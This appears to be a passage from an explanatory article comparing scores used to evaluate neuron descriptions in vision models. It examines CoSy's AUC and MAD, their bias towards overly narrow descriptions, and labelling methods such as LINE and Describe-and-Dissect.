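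They reduce every evaluation of a description to two lists with one entry per image. One list holds the neuron's activations, and the other records which images show the described concept. A score measures how well the two lists match. This let them apply 18 different scores to the same neurons and labelled data.

### Removing labels and adding false ones

Both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests start from a correct description and make some of its labels wrong. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that show the concept, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labelled images by also labelling random ones that don't show the concept, as if the description were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, counted any drop of more than 0.001, and required a drop for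 more than 90% of neurons.

They ran the tests on eight sets of neurons from image and language models, using real inputs rather than generated ones. The table gives the share of neurons for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| CoSy's AUC (which they call "Inverse AUC") | 53% | over 99% |
| MAD | 60% | 99% |
| Share of top images that fit the description | 99% | 0% |
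| F1 | 94% | over 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | over 99% |

Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. CoSy's two scores reliably fell when the description became too broad but not when it became too narrow. The usual check before CoSy was to ask people whether a neuron's top images fit its description, which has the opposite weakness because it doesn't reliably catch descriptions that are too broad.

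A fall in 53% or 60% of cases is close to what chance would produce. For MAD, this is because a random half of the cat photographs activates a neuron about as strongly, on average, as all of them do, so the score is almost as likely to rise as to fall. The cat photographs that lost their label now count among the other images and raise the average activation of that group, but the effect is significant only if there are many of them. For an ideal neuron, removing half the labels lowers the AUC by 0.17 if half of all images show the concept, by 0.026 if a tenth do, and by 0.0003 if one in a thousand does, as with a single ImageNet class. In a set of bird photographs where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, AUC and MAD both passed the missing-labels test.

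Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real subcategories from WordNet, because real descriptions don't go wrong by losing a random half of their images. For neurons that stood for broad categories in ViT-B/16, the AUC fell in 54% of cases, compared with 52% with random removal. MAD fell in 52% of cases, compared with 58% with random removal.

### Cats, black cats and animals

Suppose a neuron's activation is about 1 on every image of a cat and about 0 on every other image. Of 1,000 control images, 40 show animals, 20 of these show cats, and 4 of the cats are black. CoSy generates pictures for three descriptions, and half of the "animal" pictures show cats. The F1 and correlation columns use only the real control images and assume we know what each one shows.

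| Description | AUC | MAD | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.99 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| black cat | 0.99 | 7.0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| animal | 0.74 | 3.4 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron and the share of activating images that fit the description. For "black cat" these shares are 4 of 4 and 4 of 20, so F1 is 0.33. CoSy measures something like the first share but nothing like the second, so it can't separate "black cat" from "cat". It also ranks "black cat" well above "animal", while F1 and correlation rank it below. If black cats activated the neuron more strongly than other cats, "black cat" would get a higher MAD than "cat", the correct description.

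By the same reasoning, Oikarinen and colleagues count "polka dots" as too narrow for a neuron that also responds to fire engines.

Tests with generated images can hardly avoid this bias. CoSy counts an image as showing a cat only if SDXL generated it from the prompt "cat". The 20 real cats in the control set count as images without cats, so labels are missing even for the correct description. A score that fell sharply in the missing-labels test would therefore rate "cat" lower because the neuron responds correctly to real cats. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues consider scores like AUC and MAD suitable for generated data, but they advise against relying on them alone.

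Their remedy is to add a measure of coverage on real images. People could look at the images that activate the neuron most and count how many fit the description. For "black cat", about one in five would fit. A model could also judge this, or estimate how well the description fits every image, real or generated.

Another option is to combine CoSy's AUC with an AUC in the other direction, which measures how well the concept's labels pick out the strongly activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16's output neurons and 400 neurons they added for broader categories. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how well each method ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. CoSy's AUC reached 0.81, the combination 0.90 and correlation 0.94.

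MAD reached only 0.19 in this comparison, but that result may not carry over to CoSy. Oikarinen and colleagues used the plain difference between the two means, as CoSy's first version did. A "dog" neuron probably responds to pugs about as strongly as a "pug" neuron does, so wrongly describing the "dog" neuron as "pug" can produce as large a difference as a correct description. Dividing by the standard deviation would reduce the wrong description's score, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and the "dog" neuron's activation therefore varies much more across it than the "pug" neuron's does.

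The division doesn't remove the bias towards narrow descriptions, though. CoSy uses the same control images for every description of a neuron, so it divides all the descriptions' scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

### A labelling method that resembles the test

LINE, the labelling method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for a description much as CoSy tests one. It starts with the names of the five ImageNet classes whose photographs activate the neuron most, plus five random class names. From their scores, a small language model generates a new concept. SDXL generates five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model writes a summary of the three best concepts as another candidate, and LINE returns the candidate with the highest score.

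For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the starting list included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. The score for "pool table" suggests that the neuron also responds to something besides weights, but the search stayed with gym equipment. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this as a limitation of LINE, which can follow the highest-scoring direction and neglect a neuron's other features.

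Across six networks, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 and a MAD of 3.71, against CLIP-Dissect's 0.84 and 2.74. LINE had an advantage because it chooses the concept whose SDXL pictures activate the neuron most, and CoSy then measures activations on more SDXL pictures. To see how much the shared generator mattered, Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to FLUX.1 and left CoSy unchanged. LINE's AUC fell to 0.93 and its MAD to 3.41, so most of its lead remained. LINE still had the advantage of selecting descriptions by nearly the same criterion that CoSy uses to score them.

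They therefore added the correlation score, a test without generated images that Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates how well the description fits each photograph in a validation set. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. Photographs that activate the neuron without fitting the description lower the score, so it accounts for coverage. LINE scored 0.047 with SDXL and 0.046 with FLUX.1, the highest overall averages of the methods compared.

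The comparison also included Describe-and-Dissect, which crops images that strongly activate a neuron, then uses one model to describe the crops and a language model to summarise the descriptions. A bug in its code affected its results on the two vision transformers, so the table averages the published scores over the four convolutional networks only.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
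| LINE | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC, but its correlation is clearly higher than that of CLIP-Dissect or INVERT and matches LINE's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low CoSy scores, like FALCON's, to cropping. They give "various perched creatures" as an example of its overly broad descriptions. This fits the cat example, where a broad description scores poorly on CoSy but covers more of what activates the neuron. The two tests would lead a researcher to opposite choices between CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

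For individual neurons too, a high AUC or MAD for LINE's description was only weakly associated with a high correlation score. LINE's search also improved AUC and MAD far more than correlation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues skipped the search and took the best concept from the starting list, the average AUC was 0.90, the MAD 3.01 and the correlation 0.045. The search's ten rounds of proposals raised the AUC by 0.05 and the MAD by almost a quarter, but the correlation by only 0.002. On three of the six networks, the starting list alone had the higher correlation.

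Joining LINE's three best concepts into one description had the reverse effect, raising the AUC only from 0.95 to 0.96 but the correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. Three concepts usually cover more of a neuron's activating images than one, but coverage barely affects CoSy's scores. The difference may also be partly because an AUC of 0.95 leaves little room for improvement.

The correlation score has problems too. All these values are very low, and it is unclear how high a correct description of a hidden neuron would score. Most photographs don't show the concept, but SigLIP's estimates still vary among them for unrelated reasons, which lowers the correlation. SigLIP also makes mistakes. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test with the added broad categories, correlation reached 0.94 with the dataset's own labels but 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates. CoSy's AUC fell by a similar amount, from 0.81 to 0.54,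 so correlation still performed better.

### Other versions of the test

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) also tests descriptions on generated images but changes the score. It divides a neuron's average activation on the generated images by its highest activation on any real image. A value of 1 means that the generated images activate the neuron, on average, as strongly as the real image that activates it most. The paper reports this value alongside an AUC like CoSy's and the correlation score.

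Bouanani and colleagues build their labelling method on SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens converts a neuron's most activating images into CLIP vectors, averages them and picks the label whose vector is most similar to the average. For each of those images, Bouanani and colleagues also find a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly, and subtract what the two have in common.

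The photographs that most activated one neuron nearly all showed spiders in webs. Earlier methods labeled the neuron "spider" or "garden spider", but images generated from those labels activated it only weakly. The new method chose "spider web", and images generated from that label activated it strongly. Generated images help here because they can show a spider without its web, which the neuron's top photographs rarely do.

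The top method depended on the score. With labels from a fixed vocabulary, the new method averaged 0.41 on relative activation, against 0.37 for Linear Explanations, a method by Oikarinen and Weng that fits its descriptions to activations across all images. Both scored 0.87 on AUC, and Linear Explanations led on correlation, 0.28 to 0.24. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations is suited to the correlation score because it learns from the same kind of estimates.

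*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of generated images that activate a neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. A generated image that outranks 90% of the control images adds nothing to this share but counts as 0.9 in CoSy's AUC. The share still measures what Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, which fell for only 46% of neurons in the missing-labels test. It therefore has the same bias towards narrow descriptions.

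On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method averaged 86%, CLIP-Dissect 58%, and MILAN and FALCON 46% each. The lead of Ji and colleagues' method is partly circular, because it discards descriptions that score below the average and then recalculates the average from the rest. Without this step it scored 73%. It also skips neurons with no clear preference for particular images, which probably makes the remaining ones easier to describe.

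MILAN's 46% is hard to reconcile with CoSy's results. If 46% of the generated images outrank 99% of the real ones, the AUC is about 0.7 when the other generated images rank no better than chance, and at least 0.45 even when they all rank last. Kopf and colleagues measured 0.44 for MILAN in the same layer of a ResNet50. Differences in the neurons tested or the descriptions discarded might explain the gap, but the two studies agree only in ranking CLIP-Dissect ahead of MILAN.

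All these versions need a generator that can draw what the network was trained to recognise. Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. The generator's pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture. CLIP-Dissect's share was 43% on this network, compared with 57% on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and their own method's was 75%, compared with 84%. The generator may not be the only cause. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of output neurons were also further from the correct class names on the satellite network, so its descriptions of hidden neurons may have been worse too.

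The test may be impossible for medical images. Bouanani and colleagues applied their method to a model that detects skin cancer and dropped both generated-image scores because they had no suitable generator. They reported only the correlation score, replacing SigLIP with DermLIP, a model trained to match dermatology images with text.
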